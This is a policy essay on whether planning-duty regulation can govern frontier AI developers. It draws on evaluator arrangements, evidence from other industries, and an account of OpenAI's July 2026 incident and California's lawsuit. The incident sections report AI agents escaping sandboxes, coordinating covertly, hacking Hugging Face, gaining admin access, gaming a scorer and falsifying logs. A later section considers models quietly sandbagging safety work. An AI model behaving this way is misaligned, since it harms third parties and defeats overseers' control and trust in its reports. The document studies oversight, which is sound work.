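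*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that it is not. The essay says that METR has too few staff, that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows it, and that its social ties to AI companies would disqualify an accountant. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's later willingness to criticise somewhat weakens the objection about social ties, but not the one about authority.

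OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their terms. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' controls and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

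The nonprofit lab Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and can publish which requests OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so the public might never see Transluce's findings about a similar model.

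Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on a pre-approved list. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations really seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

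Apollo can explain these limits publicly, and OpenAI may not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits an essential part of the deal. That right may prove important because, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale think the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

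### What legal verification would add

Anthropic's arrangement is closer than OpenAI's to what outside experts have recommended. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear way to escalate concerns. OpenAI's pilots are too short to meet these recommendations, though the company intends to give Transluce broader access in early 2027.

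Both arrangements lack the regulator that legal verification needs. Each developer chose its evaluators and agreed the terms with them, and no law obliges either developer to act on what the evaluators find. A state sees the same redacted report as everyone else unless it uses its own investigative powers. At OpenAI, Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee can also hear disputes about access, but it is part of the organisation under review.

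A statute could keep the evaluators and change whom they answer to. The regulator would assign them, pay them from the levy and receive their unredacted reports, while the public would get a version with trade secrets removed. The regulator, not the developer, would decide what counted as a trade secret. A developer that refused access would break the law, and if the evaluators reported that it had departed from its plan, the regulator would have to respond. The European Commission's powers to inspect models already provide the legal basis for part of this.

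Random assignment would be harder to arrange, because few organisations can do the work and METR already works inside both companies. Until more evaluators exist, the regulator could at least rotate them between developers and bar them from taking a job with a company they had recently reviewed.

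## What planning mandates achieved in food, chemicals and workplace safety

Some planning duties have been in force for more than 30 years, long enough for researchers to check whether they reduced harm. Pollution, illness and injuries also change for other reasons, so the best studies compare regulated sites with similar sites that had no such duty. These studies find gains, but most are modest and some depend on how inspectors enforce the rule.

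### Toxic chemicals

The strongest evidence comes from laws like the Massachusetts toxics act, which took effect in fourteen US states in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, treated the difference between states as a natural experiment and followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants with a planning duty cut their total toxic releases by more than other plants. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source rather than treat it afterwards.

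In an earlier version of the analysis, facilities with a planning duty reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable facilities without one, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*. If, for example, a plant with the duty cut 100,000 pounds and a similar plant without it cut 40,000, only the 60,000-pound difference would count as an effect of the law.

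Massachusetts required only the plan. If most of the 14 laws worked similarly, many plants must have found changes that were worth making anyway, as in Coglianese and Lazer's Scenario B, so the result is weaker evidence about expensive remedies, such as delaying an AI model to repair a flaw.

Plants also report their own releases, so reported releases may fall even when pollution does not. Coglianese and Nash warn that a firm can cut its use of a chemical to just below the threshold at which the rule applies, without becoming much safer. Bennear checked for one sign of this by testing whether regulated plants reported fewer chemicals. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* reports that recorded releases can rise or fall depending on whether regulators can verify them. AI incident reports have the same weakness. A developer that studies its models more closely will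 probably find more misbehaviour, so a rise in reports could mean that the law is working.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* follows nearly 6,500 facilities over 16 years and estimates that state pollution prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11% to 15%. Those programmes included more than planning mandates, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

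An average over many years can also hide changes in the effect. The gains from planning could fade, because a plant makes the cheap improvements under its first plan and has fewer left to find later. The gains could also come late. Some experts at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarise expected the largest effects when a company next designed a product line or production process, since new information takes time to reach its engineers. A frontier developer trains new models much more often than a factory rebuilds its production line, so both the gains and the fading could come sooner.

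### Food

The government's early figures for HACCP in meat and poultry looked impressive. Salmonella became about 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, and illnesses from the bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001.

These figures don't show that HACCP caused the improvement. The rule applied to the whole industry, so there were no similar unregulated American plants to compare against. The salmonella standards and testing that accompanied HACCP could also have made plants cleaner. The illness figures are even harder to interpret, because people also catch these bacteria from other foods and from careless cooking.

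A voluntary programme for metal-finishing firms shows that before-and-after comparisons can mislead. More than 300 firms joined the Environmental Protection Agency's Strategic Goals Program and reduced their environmental impact compared with 1992. But the programme only began in 1998, and many of the improvements came earlier. Coglianese and Nash report that the legal scholar Jason Scott Johnston concluded the programme had a limited effect at best.

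The evidence on fruit juice is better. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, analysed federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change over the same period in a group the rule did not cover. They estimate that the juice rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compare favourably with its costs.

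That is a small number next to the 76 million illnesses a year that federal health officials linked to unsafe food, as Coglianese and Lazer note. But juice is a small part of what people eat, and many cases of food poisoning never enter official records.

Besides a plan, the juice rule requires processors to apply a treatment that cuts the most resistant relevant microbe at least 100,000-fold. Minor and Parrett's estimate is therefore good evidence for a planning duty combined with a strict performance standard, but it can't show how much the planning contributed. A legislature regulating AI could copy only the planning duty, since alignment has no equivalent treatment.

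### Workplace injuries and what inspectors check

Since 1991, California has required employers to have an Injury and Illness Prevention Program. An employer must tell workers about risks, survey the workplace regularly, fix the hazards it finds, train its staff and investigate the causes of injuries. State inspectors must check compliance with the rule during every safety inspection.

In 2012 RAND, a research organisation, published the first evaluation of the rule. Its researchers compared injury rates before and after inspections carried out up to 2006 at businesses in manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care. Inspectors found a violation of the rule in about a quarter of inspections, most often because the employer had no written programme.

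Citing an employer for not having the written document did not measurably reduce injuries. But when inspectors cited an employer for breaking one of the more specific requirements, its injury rate fell by more than 20% over the next two years. According to EHS Today's *Adequate Enforcement of Cal-OSHA’s I2P2 Can Reduce Injuries* (2012), inspectors have to do more than review the written document.

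Inspectors cited the specific requirements in only about 5% of inspections. Even if every such citation cut injuries by 20%, the average effect across all inspections would be only about 1%. According to Insurance Journal (2012), the results raised the question of whether more firms had similar problems that inspectors missed.

The 20% figure may also be too high. Levine (2012) told a US House committee that inspectors often visit after an accident or complaint, and that injury rates usually fall soon after a sharp rise whether or not anyone inspects. If a factory that normally has ten injuries a year has 16 in a bad year and then returns to ten, its injuries fall by 38% even if the inspection had no effect.

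RAND's comparison between the two kinds of citation reduces this problem, because both groups of employers had an inspection, but doesn't remove it. An inspector investigating an accident might be more likely to notice poor training than one on a routine visit, so employers cited for specific failures may have had more of these temporary rises.

*The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (2010) supports a similar conclusion about workplace safety committees. It reports that injuries fell no faster at firms that joined the programme than at firms that didn't. Among the firms that joined, injuries fell more where compliance was good, and firms that trained their committee members as required did reduce injuries. So many firms broke the requirements that the study couldn't detect an overall effect. Firms that comply well may also be better managed in other ways, so the training may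 not explain the whole reduction.

Under the current AI laws, the easiest violation for a state to prove is that a developer has published no framework. A better inspection would choose a safeguard from the framework, such as a monitor on internal agents, and check whether staff read its alerts last month and what they did about them. The evidence from California's employers suggests that enforcement prevents harm when it checks whether a plan is followed, not just whether it exists.

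### Distrust inside two mining companies

A company can fully support a safety system at head office and still fail to use it properly at its sites. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, studied this at 13 Australian mines owned by two companies. They conducted 151 interviews at the mines, about half with managers and the rest with other employees, and spoke to 12 corporate managers.

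The first company, which the researchers call Minerals Inc, had adopted an ambitious safety system about seven years earlier. Every mine had to follow the same corporate standards and undergo the same audits. The company considered its rules stricter than the law, and its recorded incidents fell steadily. But when they ranked five of its mines using five years of injury and audit data, the worst mine performed twice as badly as the best.

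The greatest obstacle was distrust between workers and managers, which was severe at the three low-ranked mines and much weaker at the two high-ranked ones. Workers who distrusted managers were less likely to report incidents because they feared punishment. Some ignored safety procedures because they thought the company had written them to protect itself. At some mines, older miners told younger ones about past betrayals, so workers dismissed even sincere safety efforts.

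Managers also hindered the system. The lowest-level managers, known as deputies, worked underground with their crews, mostly out of sight of senior staff. They were reluctant to enforce rules against their friends, and several felt humiliated when a supervisor overruled them for putting safety ahead of production. Some middle managers saw the system as paperwork and let overdue safety tasks pile up.

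At the second company, many mine managers distrusted head office. One mine required workers to complete a written safety analysis before each new job, but workers said managers got angry about the time it took. An inspector who read only the procedure would have missed this.

These interviews cannot prove that distrust caused the injuries. A serious accident can make workers distrust their managers, and the researchers deliberately chose both good and bad mines. But because all of Minerals Inc's mines had the same formal system, that system cannot explain the large difference between them. Gunningham and Sinclair also note that Australian mining became substantially safer from the 1990s as companies adopted these systems, so they do not consider the systems useless. In a later study of ten sites at three coal companies, they examined how managers could build trust.

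An AI developer's plan similarly depends on people who may not want to follow it. Suppose an engineer sees an agent tamper with its logs a week before a release. If colleagues who reported such things were blamed for delays, the engineer may decide the logs were probably faulty. California's anonymous reporting channel could help with serious dangers, but a safety system also needs people to report small oddities before anyone knows whether they are serious. A reviewer could check for reluctance to report by interviewing junior staff in several teams, instead of relying on the executive responsible for the framework.

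### Why supporters want other rules as well

Coglianese helped develop the theory of management-based regulation. He and Nash conclude that management-based strategies deserve more use, but that their results are "unlikely to be significant or reliable enough" to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. Their conclusion covers voluntary programmes and private mandates as well as government regulation.

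The reviewed studies had mixed results. Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing facilities and compared those that had adopted an environmental management system because a customer required it with those that had no system. The first group reported better energy use, more recycling and fewer spills, but not significantly better results on the air and water emissions that the law already regulated. The facilities assessed their own performance, so even the good results are somewhat uncertain.

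Enforcing older rules can also account for much of an improvement. After the Environmental Protection Agency set a goal of making Boston's Charles River fit for fishing and swimming by 2005, the water became much cleaner. Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson found that inspections and enforcement actions played a major role. Many of the experts Coglianese and Nash consulted thought planning would work best, or would work only, if firms also faced a credible threat of conventional regulation.

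Many also believed that the biggest environmental improvements require large investments or a different business strategy, and doubted that planning alone would lead firms to make these changes. That fits the two-stage model and is a serious warning for alignment, where the most important remedy might be to delay or withdraw a company's best AI model.

Some other objections are less relevant to frontier developers. Small businesses may lack the staff to run a good management system, but companies that can train a frontier model can afford one. Compliance also costs money. One expert estimated that paperwork for the Clean Air Act's chemical accident rule took close to 100,000 hours of management time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Even that entire cost would be small for a developer with billions in revenue, though its best alignment researchers' time may be much scarcer than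 its money.

Coglianese and Nash were writing about pollution, where governments could often set an emissions limit or require a proven technology instead of requiring plans. Regulators cannot yet do either for hidden misalignment, so even a planning duty with modest effects could be worth having.

### Rare catastrophes

Most of these studies count common events. Rare disasters are much harder to study. The US pipeline safety regulator asked the National Academies committee whose classification of rules appeared earlier to examine this problem. The committee's 2018 report draws on research and on case studies of how four countries regulate two high-hazard industries.

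Committee member Cary Coglianese and staff director Thomas Menzies summarise the findings in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017). The committee concluded that management-based rules can be valuable against complex risks that differ from site to site. But it is inherently difficult to tell whether a rule prevents catastrophes that are already rare, and these rules don't require firms to show that they have reduced major accidents.

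The committee's support therefore depends on the regulator being able to audit firms and motivate them to comply, and on firms being able to analyse their own risks and act on the results. Coglianese and Menzies write that if these abilities are missing and nobody can create them, regulators should expect the rules to work less well than they hope. Frontier developers only partly meet the condition for firms.

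Paul Kleindorfer analysed nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities. Yet in 2006, 14 years after the federal process safety rule, the available accident data were still not enough to establish which features of a safety management system prevent rare, severe accidents.

### How many incidents an AI study would need

Frontier AI has far fewer firms than these sectors and no record of the catastrophes lawmakers most fear. A simple calculation shows how much this limits what anyone can learn from incident counts.

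Imagine two equal groups of developers, only one of which has a planning duty. Suppose the group without the duty has n serious incidents over some period, and the duty reduces incidents by a fraction r. The expected difference between the groups is r × n. If incidents happen independently, chance alone makes that difference vary with a standard deviation of about √((2 − r) × n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for n gives:

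n = 7.84 × (2 − r) / r²

Now suppose each group contains six developers, and each developer without the duty has one serious incident every two years. That makes three incidents a year in the unregulated group:

| Reduction caused by the duty | Incidents needed in the unregulated group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 350 | About 120 years |
| 50% | About 47 | About 16 years |
| 90% | About 11 | About 4 years |

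The last row is only a rough guide because the approximation is less accurate for small numbers. But an effect as large as the one RAND found would be almost impossible to detect, even for incidents much more common than catastrophes. AI methods would also change completely during the study.

Finding the two groups would be just as hard. Bennear could compare plants in different states, but the same few AI companies operate in California, New York and Europe. A developer that improves its training to comply with one state's law will probably sell the improved model everywhere. Comparing companies that signed the EU's Code with those that refused would not solve this, because more careful companies may be more likely to sign.

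A regulator could learn more by studying frequent failures inside each company. For example, it could randomly choose half of a developer's internal projects for close inspection, then compare how often agents in each half use forbidden credentials. Like the most useful part of the workplace research, this would compare different kinds of enforcement. The comparison would understate the effect of close inspection if teams shared the same models and learned from each other's inspections.

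A clear fall in common failures might not mean that disasters had become less likely. RAND found fewer injuries at some California businesses, but Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012) reports no evidence that the statewide death rate fell after the rule took effect. Deaths are rarer and harder to study, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. But serious accidents can also have different causes from common ones. A mine can prevent slips and strains without making an explosion less likely, and a developer can stop its agents from misusing passwords without learning whether a more capable model would resist being shut down.

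## How a planning duty for alignment fails, and how the failure shows

Serious AI incidents are too rare for a regulator to judge a planning duty by counting them. It has to look inside each company for signs that the duty isn't working. The theory and the record in other industries suggest four failures to look for:

| Failure | Sign a regulator could observe | Innocent explanation to rule out |
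|---|---|---|
| Paper compliance | The plan names a safeguard, but nobody reads its alerts or can name a decision it changed | The company achieved the same protection in a way it had not written down |
| Hazards left out because finding them is costly | An outsider, or a search after an accident, finds a problem that the company's own records already showed | The clues looked minor until the accident explained them |
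| Plans weakened when they begin to bind | The company softens a rule shortly before or after a model would trigger it | New evidence showed that the rule was badly designed |
| Plans that do not cover where the harm arises | A serious incident happens in an activity outside the plan's scope | The hazard was new, and the company extends the plan after the first incident |

The two-stage incentive model explains why a company might avoid looking for expensive flaws, and why it might rewrite a plan that has become expensive to follow. A regulator can look for all these signs without deciding whether any AI model is aligned, but it needs dated copies of the plan, the monitoring alerts, and a record of what staff decided to do about those alerts.

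### OpenAI's July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. Some of the agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. This is the sequence according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

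| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, left each other messages in a shared software service, then reached the internet | An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour late in the month |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network during a cybersecurity test | Investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the shared service, which they had already taken control of | Took the service offline, added protections and resumed testing |
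| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 16–17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after it disclosed a break-in |
| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up an alert, linked its agents to the break-in and disclosed this publicly |

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. A few of those that found the board refused to help.

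Many of the agents that joined had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got those answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to another motive, finding solutions online. It also reports that the scorer never checked how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

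Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records. A regulator that relies on a developer's logs would have to find out which logs an agent could alter.

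The outside investigators had six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They report that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation did not cover the incidents during training in May, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The public therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's own account of what it knew before the attack and why it kept testing.

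### Which failures the incidents show

The July incidents are an example of harm arising in a setting that the plan did not cover. OpenAI protects its released models with standing instructions, filters and a second model that reviews risky actions. It left these out of the cybersecurity tests, partly to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that its production set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during such a test.

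OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning. They covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible but may be a little generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

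There is also good evidence that OpenAI missed a hazard it could have found. When it searched old training records, it discovered that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. The records existed before July, but nobody had searched them thoroughly for this behaviour.

It is less clear that cost was the reason. Monitoring uses a lot of computing power, and OpenAI has since promised to spend significantly more on it, but the company had already paid for the alerts that went off in June and July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though other staff had seen signs of it weeks earlier. Poor communication could explain that just as well as a reluctance to look could.

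The evidence of paper compliance is weaker. OpenAI had working security monitors, and its staff investigated the alerts and took a compromised system offline. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises that staff will triage, investigate and escalate possible safety incidents "as appropriate". In June staff triaged and investigated, but the warning apparently did not reach the people who needed it. The company has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

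Since the attack, OpenAI has required monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. But in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it expects to update the framework before any model reaches the Critical threshold, which is when the instruction to halt development would apply. In August, the company wrote that its Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". A regulator could compare the date of any change to the halt rule with the dates of the test results that might have triggered it.

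The other clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The conditions are sensible, and the announcement would make the weakening easy to see, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

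### What the law and OpenAI's frameworks required during testing

SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. A developer's framework must address the risks of internal use and describe how the developer reviews safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally" (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). But the act doesn't define internal use or set a threshold for extensive use. Running tens of thousands of agents at once sounds extensive, though OpenAI could answer that only a small number of its staff used the research model, and that they were testing it.

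Many of the act's other duties apply when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report before these tests. The act also does not require any particular isolation or monitoring.

It is also uncertain whether the attack was a critical safety incident that OpenAI had to report. No deaths or injuries were reported, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the attack would have to fall under the clause on models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls. The agents did try to fool OpenAI's scorer. The exemption for evaluations might not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it could, OpenAI had 15 days to report the incident after discovering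 it. The deadline was 4 August if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July. If the June alert counted as discovery, the deadline passed before the attack on Hugging Face was over.

European law may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work.

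OpenAI's documents are just as open to dispute. The Frontier Governance Framework, its official framework under SB 53, applies to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. In the security section, OpenAI says that it runs models in sandboxes with restricted outbound connections by default and monitors its environments continuously. California could argue that neither was true in practice. OpenAI could reply that it had sandboxes, which the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and that its security monitors were running even though its reasoning monitors were not.

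The older Preparedness Framework applies its misalignment safeguards to High models when they are deployed internally at large scale, and to Critical models during development. Neither rule covers a High model in testing unless the test counts as a large deployment. An internal group of OpenAI leaders decides unclear cases about whether the framework covers a model.

OpenAI can meet the misalignment requirement by showing, among other things, that it oversees a model closely or that the model has no means of acting on the outside world. The July tests relied heavily on isolation, which had already failed in May and June. The framework also commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working, and this commitment may fit the failure best. OpenAI reviewed and repaired the compromised service in early July, so a court would have to decide whether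 that review was good enough.

### California's complaint

On 16 November California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. The main accusations from the California Attorney General's Office are that OpenAI broke its own policies, misled the public about its safety measures, and withheld information from investigators. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

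The state alleges that OpenAI broke its policies by continuing to test despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a more specific claim, that OpenAI failed to provide the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. This claim is why the gap in monitoring matters legally. OpenAI has confirmed that its reasoning monitors did not cover the tests but has not conceded that the framework required them to.

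California also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped the test environment. According to the state, OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a loss of control, which could range from a brief escape from a sandbox to an attack on another organisation. The state describes several other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

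A list of those cases would settle the question, but the state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide full details. The state subpoenaed the company and received public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company may have lawful reasons to withhold some records, such as legal privilege or the security of systems it has not yet repaired. Still, a regulator needs to see the incidents to look for any of the four signs.

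OpenAI's August account already answers some of the allegations. The company accepts that the attack "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. But it attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents, while California calls the attack entirely foreseeable. Nobody could have foreseen the exact route, because it depended on unknown flaws. The general danger is harder to call unexpected, because OpenAI's own timeline shows that agents had already reached the internet once and taken over an internal service.

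The two sides also differ on how OpenAI found out. California writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI says it followed up its own alert on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and worked out the connection from the reply. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

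### Why California relied on older laws

California brought the case under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint's opening summary does not mention SB 53, and Headwaters Wire lists no separate claim under that law. A breach of SB 53 could still support the unfair competition claim.

The size of the penalties does not obviously explain the choice. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. With two defendants, the state would need 200 violations to reach that maximum. That might be easy if a court counted every misleading statement to a customer, but very hard if it counted only attacks.

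One explanation is that the planning duty was hard to use. To prove that OpenAI departed from its SB 53 framework, the state would have to show that the framework covered a research model in testing and that phrases such as "as appropriate" required something OpenAI did not do. Under the older laws, the state can start from what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did to other people's computers. SB 53's own ban on misleading statements is narrower.

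Prosecutors may have left out an SB 53 claim for other reasons. SB 53 had been in force for less than a year, and they may have preferred laws that courts have interpreted many times. They may have wanted to keep the case out of the dispute over whether federal law will override state AI laws. They also wanted remedies that the older laws offer, including an injunction and the return of profits. If OpenAI withheld records, the state may lack the evidence for an SB 53 claim and could try to add one later. It is also possible that OpenAI did not violate SB 53.

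The prosecutors' choice of claims is therefore weak evidence that the planning duty failed. The gaps in the duty's scope are stronger evidence, because anyone can find them in the statute and the framework without guessing at motives. They suggest that a legislature should not rely on a planning duty alone, at least when the developer can decide which internal activities the plan covers.

The case also shows that written plans can be useful even when nobody sues over the duty to write them. California can point to the Preparedness Framework as evidence of what OpenAI considered necessary. But OpenAI published that version in April 2025, before SB 53 became law, so the state would have had this evidence without it.

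### When AI models do part of the safety work

Coglianese and Lazer assumed that people would write a firm's plan and carry it out. Managers at a meat plant may cut corners, but people still design the salmonella tests. AI developers increasingly use models, the source of the risk, to monitor other models, look for flaws and do safety research. A developer could try in good faith to follow its plan and still fail because a model did some of the work badly.

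According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. OpenAI's response to the July attack also relies partly on AI. The company plans to use models to read other models' reasoning and to continuously attack its own sandboxes to find weaknesses.

Even the outside investigators delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, because each transcript was so long. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, says in Fortune's *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that the AI analysis often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Fortune takes this as a reason to doubt that AI monitors can prevent another attack. That goes a little too far, because flagging an agent that talks about hacking a company is much easier than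 reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over several days.

Unreliable analysis is an ordinary quality problem that a developer can reduce by checking the work. A model that did worse work specifically because the work concerned safety, without reporting it, would be more worrying.

Some safety research involves tasks that look harmful, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors. A model with good intentions but a poor understanding of the project might object to such work and quietly do it badly.

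The planning duty could fail if a model does poor safety work without saying so, whatever its motive. Suppose a developer asks a model to build a difficult test for deception, and the model objects to the work but doesn't say so. It produces a weak test, and other models pass. The developer then records in its plan that it looked for deception and found none. Everyone at the company may believe this, and a reviewer of the plan would see a completed analysis. The fault would be easier to fix if the model had openly refused.

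A regulator could ask every developer to check for this by giving a model matched tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research to make models more capable. Suppose, for illustration, that a model would complete 40% of the graded items under the first description and 50% under the second. By the same method as the earlier calculation for incidents, detecting that difference with 80% probability takes

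n = 7.84 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.10² ≈ 380

graded items under each description, if the items are independent. That is affordable for a frontier developer. The sign of failure would be a consistent gap that the model does not disclose.

The comparison works only if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. This is a serious problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which mentions being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol does. The newsletter Transformer reports that Apollo Research considered its own tests of Astra much less informative for this reason. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions, and that the evidence of it evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so. A developer could depend less on any one model by having people, or another company's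 model, redo a random sample of the safety work. The plan would have to record which work each model did so that a reviewer knows what to check.
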